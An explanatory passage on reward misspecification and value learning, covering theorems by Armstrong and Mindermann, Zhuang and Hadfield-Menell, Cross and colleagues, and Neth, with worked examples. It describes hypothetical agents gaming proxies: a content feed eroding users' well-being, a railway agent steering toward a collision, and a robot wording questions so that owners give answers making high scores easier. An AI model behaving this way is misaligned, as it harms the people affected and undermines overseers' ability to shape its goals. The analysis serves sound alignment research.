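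Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the strange ones. A sensible account has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, so the account seems to need information that isn't in the behaviour. Thousands of years of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

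The weakest step is the conjecture that the sensible account of human behaviour is longer than it needs to be. Human behaviour is complicated, so a long account isn't necessarily too long. If people pursue their wants with flawed planning, the sensible account might be the shortest program for their behaviour, and the strange accounts would then be slightly longer. The same reasoning may also rule out simplicity as a guide to physics, since one could replace the laws of physics with a single law that lists every event, and few people accept that conclusion. But even if the objection succeeds, the sensible account is shorter by only a few lines of code, which is a small margin over an account that says the person wants the mugs broken.

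### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. They think a few of these assumptions plus enough data might be sufficient. People routinely judge one another to be irrational and often agree in these judgments, so they must share some such assumptions.

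*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes an assumption called resource rationality, which treats people's mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention fairly well. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. On this view, the courier breaks mugs because checking every shelf would take too long, and what she does when she has time to think is better evidence of what she wants. A planner that works hard to achieve the opposite of its aims becomes very improbable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that the assumption "may avoid" the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice.

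Some ambiguity also remains even under the assumption. If the courier skips a shelf, she may care little about the mugs on it, or she may care a lot but find checking very tiring. Watching her on quiet days, or with more valuable objects, would help to distinguish these explanations.

She could also say that she wants the mugs intact. Formally, speech is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, and a perverse enough planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants. But we can rule that out by assuming only that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to lie. The formula used to learn rewards from comparisons already makes a similar assumption, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to learning from silent observation than to learning from comparisons. Learning from comparisons is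 still open to smaller errors. If raters reliably favour longer answers, the formula treats length as something they value, and more comparisons from the same raters won't correct it.

### Partial preferences

Armstrong's later work looks for evidence in the mental models people use to make judgements. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions and the method for combining the results. The agenda starts with partial preferences, in which a person pictures a small part of the world and compares situations that differ in one respect. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "I don't like getting punched". Short hypothetical questions can bring out these judgements, though some questions need a chain of reasoning, such as whether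 ten firefighters should try to save a relic from the burning Notre-Dame cathedral if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die.

Armstrong's first formal version of partial preferences, in *Partial preferences and models*, describes a world by a list of variables and splits them into a foreground and a background. The person prefers one foreground setting to another when the background is the same. He soon replaced this version. According to *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, it couldn't express simple thoughts such as "the more people smile, the better the world is", which ranks many settings rather than two.

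A supervisor who says it is bad for a delivery robot to block a fire door is probably picturing people who need to get out through it. If the fire is on the other side of the door, her judgement doesn't clearly apply. An ordinary reward model would record her judgement but not the situation she was picturing, so it could extend the judgement to cases she never meant.

Armstrong would combine these fragments into one value function by grouping similar judgements, extending each to every possible situation, weighting it by how strongly the person holds it, and adding up the results. He would adjust the weights using people's views about their own values, and give less weight to judgements about very unfamiliar situations. He wants a single function because he expects it to be more stable than a loose collection of preferences and easier to transfer to another system.

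Both the extending and the adding are open to objection. Someone may value happy conscious experience but have no idea how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is having any. More judgements about people and dogs won't answer that, and it isn't obviously a machine learning problem. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong discusses how to extend concepts sensibly when the world changes, as physicists did with mass after special relativity, and whether there is only one way to do it. Armstrong's talk *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could have held all three commitments strongly and together. After Yugoslavia broke up, the commitments conflicted, and what he had said before might not have determined which he would keep.

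Adding up judgements assumes that they share a scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equal. If she did regard them as equal, an extra $100 in one country would decide her choice, and it probably wouldn't. A single number for each option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Eckersley goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing from impossibility results in ethics that a general AI system shouldn't have a utility function at all.

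Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a decision in stages. People evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where they can, then act on a ranking that may have gaps. Armstrong could reply that a system must act even when the ranking has a gap, and that an adequate compromise is better than none. But a single function doesn't show which of its rankings came from the person and which came from the method of adding the values together, so the system couldn't tell from it when to ask the person.

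### Whether there is an answer to find

Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows an employee asleep at her desk, and the owners have never considered whether the robot should tell anyone. On one view, they already have an answer, which is what they would say if they were well informed and had thought it over. The missing label is then like any other. This view fits how people talk about regret, since they often say they were wrong about what they wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to a similar standard when they tie preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed".

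On the other view, people have no answer until they consider the case, and considering it partly creates the answer. Armstrong accepts this for many values and speaks of constructing a person's value function rather than discovering it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people report different values when the order of the questions changes. They also cite a study in which some participants reversed their opinion on a puzzle about rational choice after hearing an argument for one answer.

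*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* extends the second view, arguing that human values have no fixed truth to learn. One of its main examples is that leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. This shows only that values depend on context, and a value function over complete outcomes can depend on whose party it is. In the other, stronger example, Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, but each reports how much on a private scale, so nobody can tell who wants it more. However they decide who gets it, they are adopting a convention that could have favored the other person. But this is a problem with comparing people, and it leaves open whether Alice's own values are settled.

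Effects of question order don't settle the matter either, because they could be errors around a stable opinion. A better test would be whether people reach the same answer after considering the same arguments in a different order. Suppose some owners think about theft first and decide that the robot should report what it sees, while others think about privacy first and decide that it should not. If each group then hears the other's arguments and neither changes its mind, it is hard to say what the original answer could have been. Declaring one order correct would require a standard for choosing between orders. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the same difficulty for final values, since judging one against another seems to require a further standard.

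Neither view is plausible for every case. Before anyone asked, the owners surely had a settled opinion about burning the building down, but they may well have had none about the sleeping employee. Where they had none, the true value function V itself has a gap, so the robot's regret has no single correct value.

If asking the owners a question helps to create their answer, the wording and order of the questions influence what the robot will be told to do. A robot trained to earn high scores could then learn to ask questions in ways that lead the owners to give answers that make high scores easier to earn.

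## What happens to values left out of the objective

People with settled values can still give a system an objective that omits some of them because they are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell isolate this problem by assuming that people have a fixed value function and that the system measures every attribute in its objective perfectly, so the objective's only flaw is what it omits.

### The model

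A state of the world is a list of L numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. The true value V(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The proxy objective likewise rises with each of the J attributes it includes.

A state is feasible only if it satisfies a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute also has a floor, $b_i$, below which it can't fall. The robot moves gradually through feasible states until its proxy score reaches the highest feasible level or comes arbitrarily close to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the robot's route.

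Their example is the content feed described earlier, whose proxy includes revenue and engagement but omits diversity and well-being. True value is the sum of the four attributes. The squares of the attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the robot raises the first two together and lets the other two fall together, the feed passes through these states:

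| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades increase true value. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of the budget of 100, and cutting diversity from 7 to 6.78 frees that amount. By the last row, the robot is giving up a full point each of diversity and well-being to raise its proxy score by 0.14. True value peaks at 20, the most that the constraint allows, but the robot continues past that peak because the proxy score is still rising. Choosing other attributes for the proxy wouldn't help, because optimising any two of the four from this start ends with a true value of 14.1.

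### Two theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the robot's state converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If diversity settled above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a little more revenue. This would raise the proxy score, which depends on revenue but not on diversity. The robot wouldn't have reached the highest score, so its state couldn't have settled there.

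Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is worse off, because the omitted attribute might hardly matter or its lowest possible value might still be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be the best one.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which omissions are arbitrarily costly. For any number v, take all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true value of at least v, ignoring the floors:

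$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(s) \ge v \,\}$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every v, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if omitting any attribute can lower true value without limit. That is, for any level of true value v, however low, any proxy, and any attribute the proxy omits, fully optimising the proxy pushes true value down to v or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

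The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and has a true value of at least v. The set of acceptable states is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state, and using the freed resources to raise an included one, produces a state with a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. The new state therefore can't be acceptable. As long as the floor on the omitted attribute is low enough to permit this step, a robot that maximizes the proxy score must end in an unacceptable state. The argument works for every v.

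Conversely, if the set is not compact for some v, some attribute can rise or fall forever while true value stays at v or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that keeps improving as this happens, so a robot could optimise it completely and still keep returning to states worth at least v. Harm is therefore no longer guaranteed for every proxy, but many may still be harmful.

The content feed can't illustrate an unlimited loss, because squares grow again below zero and no attribute can fall past −10. A smaller case can. Let true value be $s_1 + s_2$, let the constraint be $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} \le 2$, and start from (0, 0). However far $s_2$ falls, $s_1$ can never exceed the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. A state worth at least v therefore needs $s_2$ to be at least v − 0.69, so the set of such states is bounded and the condition holds. If the robot optimises $s_1$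 alone, the result depends on the floor under $s_2$:

| Floor under the omitted attribute | Final value of the included attribute | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |
| −100 | 0.693 | −99.31 |

Lowering the floor from −10 to −100 lets the robot gain another 0.00002 of the included attribute by giving up 90 points of the omitted one.

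### Workers paid for what employers can measure

Economists had found a similar problem with employees almost thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond strongly to bonuses. Their explanation is that a job's tasks compete for the worker's attention, as in the earlier example of teachers and test scores.

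Suppose a courier willingly works eight hours a day and doesn't mind how she divides them between delivering parcels and keeping the fire exits clear. Her employer can measure only the parcels. On a fixed wage, she divides her time as he asks. If he adds even a tiny bonus for each parcel, she earns more by spending all eight hours on parcels. Suppose he needs both tasks done, so the value of her day is the product of the hours she spends on each. An even split is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With the bonus, the day is worth nothing, even if she works twelve hours to earn more, because she spends none of them on the exits. The best bonus is therefore zero. In less extreme cases some bonus is worth paying, but it should be smaller when the tasks that compete with the measured one are harder to measure.

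The hours she spends on the exits fall to zero for the same reason that omitted attributes fall to their floors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is among the works that treat reward specification as closely related to this economic problem. But the employer can pay a courier a fixed wage and still get useful work, while a robot whose reward never varies has no incentive to do anything in particular. Firms also have non-financial instruments. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to ones in which firms use these instruments extensively.

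### Whether the attributes compete

Both theorems assume that C rises with every attribute, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Attributes can still rise together while some resources are unused. If the feed started at (1, 1, 5, 5), it would be using only 52 of its 100 units, and the robot could raise revenue for a while without cutting anything. Once the spare units ran out, it would start taking resources from diversity and well-being.

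An omitted attribute is safer if the included one depends on it. Suppose unhappy users leave the feed, but keeping users very happy means showing few adverts. Let $D$ be users' well-being, let the most revenue the feed can earn be $4D - D^2$, and let true value be revenue plus well-being. At a well-being of 1, revenue is 3 and true value is 4. A robot that maximizes only revenue will raise well-being to 2, where revenue peaks at 4 and true value is 6. The best state for people has a well-being of 2.5 and a true value of 6.25, so the regret is only 0.25. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because raising well-being increases the possible revenue, instead of reducing it, until well-being reaches 2.

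However, the robot protects users' well-being only as far as doing so increases revenue. If the company buys its last rival and users have no alternative, revenue may stop depending on their well-being, and the robot will then reduce it like any other attribute omitted from the objective.

A correlation in past data is even weaker protection. Revenue and well-being might have gone together across past feeds only because well-run companies were good at both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target doesn't establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy score also has the highest expected true value. The correlation describes observed outcomes, while the robot searches for ways to raise the proxy, including ones that don't raise the target. In the feed, the proxy and true value rise together until the proxy score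 reaches 10, and data from that stretch alone would show a strong positive correlation.

### Whether returns diminish

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources allocated to it. In the feed, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue increases true value. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. At (7, 7, 1, 1) sensitivity is about 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for diversity, the reverse of the starting values.

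When V and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed for an extra unit of an attribute never shrink towards zero, the compactness condition provably holds if sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as an attribute grows. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. The condition also holds in the exponential example, which violates the requirement on resources because an extra unit of $s_2$ needs almost none when $s_2$ is very low.

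Omitting a value can be harmless if returns don't diminish. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, x and y, that can sum to at most 5. True value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The robot drives x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 predicts, but people would want this too, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x.

The result changes if the designers leave out y instead. Suppose each attribute has a floor of −b. Optimising x alone then leads to x = 5 + b and y = −b, which has a true value of 5 − b, so the loss grows without limit as the floor drops. Without diminishing returns, the harm therefore depends on which attribute the designers omit, whereas every omission is harmful if returns diminish and the floors are low enough. Designers who could reliably identify the attributes that matter most would have less to fear when returns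 don't diminish, but these attributes are often the hardest to measure.

### How low the floors are

Neth's main objection to Theorem 2 is that it shows optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low enough, but the actual floors may be higher than that. In his example, happiness x and beauty y can't fall below zero, true value is x + y, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The compactness condition holds. A robot that optimises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. If it started from (3, 3), people lose 1.75. If it started from (2, 2), they gain 0.25, because beauty couldn't fall far enough to cancel out the extra happiness. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us". In this respect he finds the compactness condition too weak to explain why optimising a proxy harms people.

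He also finds the condition too strong. Suppose V never drops below some number m. Every state is then worth at least m, so the set in Theorem 2 contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint. This set extends to minus infinity, so the condition fails. Yet we can squeeze the values of x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states people prefer. The robot behaves as before and leaves people in the same state. The condition therefore depends on which numbers we assign to outcomes, but the harm does not, at least if harm means ending up in a state people like less.

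Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Optimising the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it can't produce the best outcome. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement wouldn't leave every unrepresented party with nothing. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In his example, Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails from (2, 2).

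Actual Balance does not hold in every case where optimising the proxy causes harm. In the content feed, optimising the proxy lowers true value from 16 to 14.1. But a state with no community well-being can still be worth 17.3 if the other three attributes share the resources equally, and so can a state with no diversity. Both are better than the starting state, so Actual Balance fails. A weaker condition would cover this case, requiring only that every state with all the omitted attributes at their floors be worse than the starting state. This is enough because, by Theorem 1, the robot ends up in such a state.

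These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, since they stipulate that being at the floor is bad. But people can judge them case by case. The owners of a delivery robot can ask whether any number of extra parcels would make up for having every fire exit blocked, which is easier to judge than whether a set is compact.

Neth also separates two measures of the damage. The first, regret, compares the final state with the best feasible one, and the second compares it with the starting state. For the feed, the first loss is 5.9 and the second is 1.9. If the designers could find and optimise the true value function while giving up less than 5.9 in value, that would be better than fully optimising the proxy. In the example of happiness and beauty, starting from (2, 2), the first loss is 2.4 and the second is −0.25, so people would see their lives improve and might never notice how much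 more they could have had.

### How far the optimisation goes

The theorems establish where the robot ends up if it never stops, but not how soon the harm begins. In the feed example, true value peaks when the proxy score is at 71% of its maximum and doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy score passes 99%, so a robot that stopped at 90% would have done the users good. In the exponential example, (0, 0) is already the best feasible state, so the first step does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their basic model allows a robot to give up a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy as soon as it starts.

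Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimisation, true value can become negatively correlated with the proxy and fall without bound, and it treats this outcome as plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more cautious, arguing that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce true value because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The theorems are compatible with both positions. They prove that true value falls under stated conditions, but whether a particular system meets those conditions, or optimises hard enough for them to matter, is an empirical question.

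Other people and events can also keep an omitted attribute from falling to its minimum. For example, a caretaker may clear the fire exit every time the robot blocks it. Neth accepts that a robot with limited control over the world might never drive every omitted attribute to its minimum, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this because outside events can make things worse as easily as better. He also expects the problem to matter more for AI than for human organisations, because developers often train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure and may deploy them on a very large scale.

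Designers can also limit the process deliberately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can gain from a robot that holds the omitted attributes constant, or from one that optimises the proxy slowly and without wasting resources while people keep revising it.

### Objectives that include every attribute

Neth doubts that anyone could write down an objective that includes every attribute, which would be the obvious response to these results. He calls a proxy that omits some attributes a subset proxy, and criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for representing only this kind, since proxies can also differ from true value in other ways.

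A proxy might instead measure something that people don't care about in itself, such as step count as a stand-in for health. Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to this case, because its proof requires only that the proxy increase with whatever it measures. If health and steps compete for resources, a robot that optimises steps alone will drive health to its minimum. A proxy might also include every attribute but combine them too simply. For example, if true value is a weighted sum of x and y but nobody knows the weights, the designers might use x + y. Theorem 1 doesn't apply in this case because the proxy omits no attributes.

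Cross and colleagues consider this last possibility separately from their results on how often an agent's values disagree with people's. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function that rises with every attribute people care about but may weigh them differently than people do. In their example, people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b.

How much value people lose this way depends on which combinations of a and b are feasible. Suppose neither attribute can be negative. If a and b can sum to at most 10, people want (10, 0), which is worth 20 to them. The agent chooses (0, 10), which is worth 10 to them, so they lose half the available value. If instead the squares of a and b can sum to at most 100, people want roughly (8.9, 4.5), worth 22.4. The agent chooses (4.5, 8.9), worth 17.9, so they lose only a fifth. In the second case, near the extremes, a little more of one attribute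 means giving up much more of the other, so people and the agent both prefer a mix and their optima are closer together.

Their Theorem 6.1 describes the worst case when the feasible set is bounded. It relies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any level of true value η below the maximum, some tradeoff proxy will push expected true value to η or below in the limit, whatever the starting point and optimisation method, if and only if some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

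The first half of the proof shows that a tradeoff proxy can't have its maximum off the frontier. From any state off the frontier, some attribute could rise without lowering the others, and the proxy would rise with it. So if every frontier state is worth more than η, no tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to end at η or below. For the second half, take any frontier state. The region of points at least as high on every attribute contains no other feasible point. Cross and colleagues build a surface that bends closely around this region and touches the feasible set only at the chosen state, then construct an increasing function that has this surface as one of its contours. Among feasible points, the function is highest at the chosen state. Any frontier state, including the one people like least, is therefore the unique optimum of some proxy that increases with every attribute they value.

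They illustrate this with a restaurant agent that buys ingredients on a fixed budget and prepares the meals. It values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Suppose the owners' value is a tenth of the number of meals plus twice the satisfaction score, while the agent counts satisfaction only once:

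| Meals served | Satisfaction | Value to the owners | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 9 | 23 | 14 |
| 100 | 7 | 24 | 17 |
| 150 | 4 | 23 | 19 |
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The agent serves 200 meals that nobody enjoys, which the owners rank last of the four options. Satisfaction falls to its lowest level, as it would have if the designers had left it out of the objective, even though the agent would have raised it if it could do so without serving fewer meals.

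Including every attribute gives the owners some protection. The agent will never buy expensive ingredients and then ruin them, because that would put it off the frontier, so the owners' loss can't exceed the gap between the best and worst frontier states. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier and every other feasible state is higher on at least one attribute. Cross and colleagues give the example of a rhombus-shaped feasible set with two such corners, and call this possible but not very natural. They consider the opposite case, in which the feasible set rules out even partial catastrophes, equally unnatural. This would happen, for example, if a single state were best on every attribute.

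The theorem assumes that designers have secured agreement about which attributes matter but none about their weights. Comparisons usually narrow the range of possible weights, as they did for the corridor robot's near-misses. If the restaurant's owners say they prefer 100 meals with a satisfaction of 7 to 200 meals with a satisfaction of 0, that answer rules out the agent's value function in the table, though a reward model might still learn another wrong weighting. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful tradeoff proxies exist. To say how likely training is to produce one, they would need a probability distribution over the value functions that might result, which their model doesn't include.

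## Whether a small error in values leads to a large loss

The best-known argument that a small error in values could cost people almost everything is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), a short essay that rests on a long series of his earlier blog posts. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Human value has many components, and for several of them, a future that lacked just that one would be worth almost nothing.
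2. Valuable things come about only because something that values them acts to create them.
3. Human values are products of our particular evolutionary history, so most other minds wouldn't share them, and a mind that lacked one would have no reason to add it.

Yudkowsky concludes that the future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

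Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples. A mind with every human value except boredom, our dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but didn't care whether the feeling matched anything real, would have the feeling without discovering anything or helping anyone. A mind that didn't value subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would.

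The examples depend on treating the components of value more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. If ten equally important components added up, and none could fall below zero, a future without one of them would still have nine-tenths of its value, whereas if they multiplied, it would have none. Subjective experience looks like a factor, because nothing else seems to matter much without it, while a taste for spicy food looks like a term. For the first premise to hold, only a few components have to be factors, but a designer who leaves a component out may not know which kind it is.

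The second premise is easier to attack. In the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, an online post about the same idea, a critic points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. The critic adds that people want many things only as means to something else, so leaving those out of a system's final goals would make no difference. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the case of boredom. Any capable agent has to try new things to find out what works, but he expects most to explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option they have found.

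The post distinguishes leaving a value out from slightly distorting the whole value function. Suppose U is the true value function and a system maximises U + W, where W is an unwanted extra that never varies by more than one point. The system can gain at most one point of W by choosing one state over another, so it never gives up more than one point of U. If losing one point of U matters little, the resulting world is good. The post concludes that values are "reasonably robust" once someone has spelled them out, and fragile only in their initial definition. More generally, if a proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the state that maximises it is at most 2ε worse than the best state.

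### One misjudged state

Designers can rarely check every state, so they may know how often a proxy is wrong but not how wrong it is at its worst. Cross and colleagues ask what a low rate of disagreement guarantees. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and people and the agent each rate every state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). Training guarantees that the two ratings differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's value function catastrophic if increasingly strong optimisation pushes expected true value down to the value of the worst state, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

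Their Theorem 4.1 covers a world in which people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally. In such a world, training can produce a catastrophic value function if and only if β is at least 1/|X|. Below this threshold, the agent can't misjudge even one state, so its values are exactly right. At or above it, the agent may match people on every state except the worst, which it rates at 1. No other state scores as high, so the agent tries to reach the worst state.

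The railway junction described earlier has four settings, and the agent misjudges only the one that causes a collision:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One way to represent gradual optimisation is to multiply the starting probability of each setting by $e^{k g}$, where g is the agent's value for it and k is the strength of optimisation, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the results are:

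| Strength k | Chance of a collision | Expected true value | Expected true value if the agent had people's values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

At a strength of 1, the misaligned agent does about as well as chance. At 50, it almost always causes the collision, while an agent with people's values almost always chooses the best setting.

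An agent that misjudges one of four settings might fail an inspection. But a junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and an agent could be right about more than 99.9999% of them and still rate a collision highest. A test of 10,000 random settings would have less than a 1% chance of including the one it misjudged. The extra settings make a random search less likely to find the collision, but stronger optimisation soon offsets this. If no other setting scores above 0.9, an optimisation strength of 139 is enough to make the collision more likely than not, compared with 11 when there are only four settings.

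The theorem is less severe if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic agent must then underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, because otherwise some method of optimisation would lead to a perfect state. Cross and colleagues prove that, if people assign at least three different values, β must exceed the share of perfect states by at least one state. If a tenth of the 20-switch settings were perfect, an agent that misjudged 5% of all settings couldn't be catastrophic in this sense. It could still cause a collision if it rated the collision setting as highly as the perfect ones, since the result would depend on how it broke the tie.

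The result is worse for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. Cross and colleagues describe a state by n numbers between 0 and 1 and assume that its value changes continuously with those numbers, reaching both 0 and 1 somewhere. Training guarantees that, for a test state drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the agent and people disagree about its value by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that a catastrophic value function always exists, however small α and β are.

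A one-dimensional case shows how the proof works. Let the states be the points on a line from 0 to 1, and let the true value of state x be x, so that 0 is the worst state and 1 the best. Let the tolerance be 0.02. Suppose the agent's values are trimmed to run from 0.01 to 0.99, which the tolerance allows, except for a spike that reaches 1 at the worst state and spans 0.0001 of the line, and a similar dip to 0 elsewhere so that the values still cover the full range. The agent's values then differ from people's by more than the tolerance on at most 0.03% of random test states, but the agent assigns its highest value to the worst state.

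Such a spike looks artificial, and a reward model that changes smoothly couldn't contain it, but smoothness helps less when states have many dimensions. A bump that extends 0.1 in every direction covers 20% of a line of length 1, but less than one part in 10^13 of a 20-dimensional unit cube, so random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Cross and colleagues call their spiked example "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strong guarantee, the most natural proxies would be well aligned. As with tradeoff proxies, they prove only that catastrophic value functions exist. They suggest estimating how likely training is to produce one by assuming that training favours simple functions. But the estimate would depend on the language used to measure simplicity, and the right choice of language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

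Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using the worst state as the benchmark for catastrophe. They argue that a capable agent that hated people would aim for that state, whereas the usual worry is an agent that pursues something else and does harm as a by-product. Their proposed scale has two reference points, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent and the value of a world arranged independently of what people want. In Minecraft, a computer game where players build with blocks, a random arrangement of blocks would contain none of the city a player had spent years building. It would also be very unlikely to contain the giant spider-shaped buildings the player dreads most. Losing the city is a catastrophe on this scale, even though a malicious agent could do worse.

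### Average error and the cases a policy reaches

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on cases like those in its training data. But low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) states. Fluri, Lang and colleagues express regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies, as Marklund and colleagues explain, so the railway agent's regret is 1, the maximum. The average misleads because optimisation pushes the policy towards outcomes that the model overrates, even if they were rare in the training data.

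In the earlier delivery robot example, the careful route is worth 4 points and the shortcut is worth 1. A reward model that scores ordinary rounds correctly but leaves out breakages gives the shortcut 6. If one in a thousand judged rounds used the shortcut, the model's average error on those thousand rounds is 0.005 points. A robot trained on this model takes the shortcut every time, so the average error on its rounds is 5 points and its regret is 3.

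A short calculation gives a condition under which regret stays low. Let V be the true value and r the reward model's score. The learned policy earns at least as high a score as the best policy, so it can be worse in true value only if the model underrates the best policy or overrates the learned one. Therefore

$$\text{regret} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}|V - r| + \mathbb{E}_{\text{learned}}|V - r|$$

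where each term is the model's average error on the outcomes that the policy reaches. The reward model's error on its own data matters only through coverage. If a policy reaches no outcome more than C times as often as the data contain it, the model's average error under that policy is at most C times its average error on the data. In the example, C is 1,000 for the shortcut, so an average error of 0.005 allows an error of up to 5. If one judged round in ten had used the shortcut, the same average error would allow at most 0.05, and the robot would have kept to the careful route.

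Low average error guarantees low regret if the data cover everything that the best policy and the learned policy do. If every outcome makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε guarantees a regret of at most ε/p. But with a million equally common outcomes, this bound guarantees regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below one ten-millionth.

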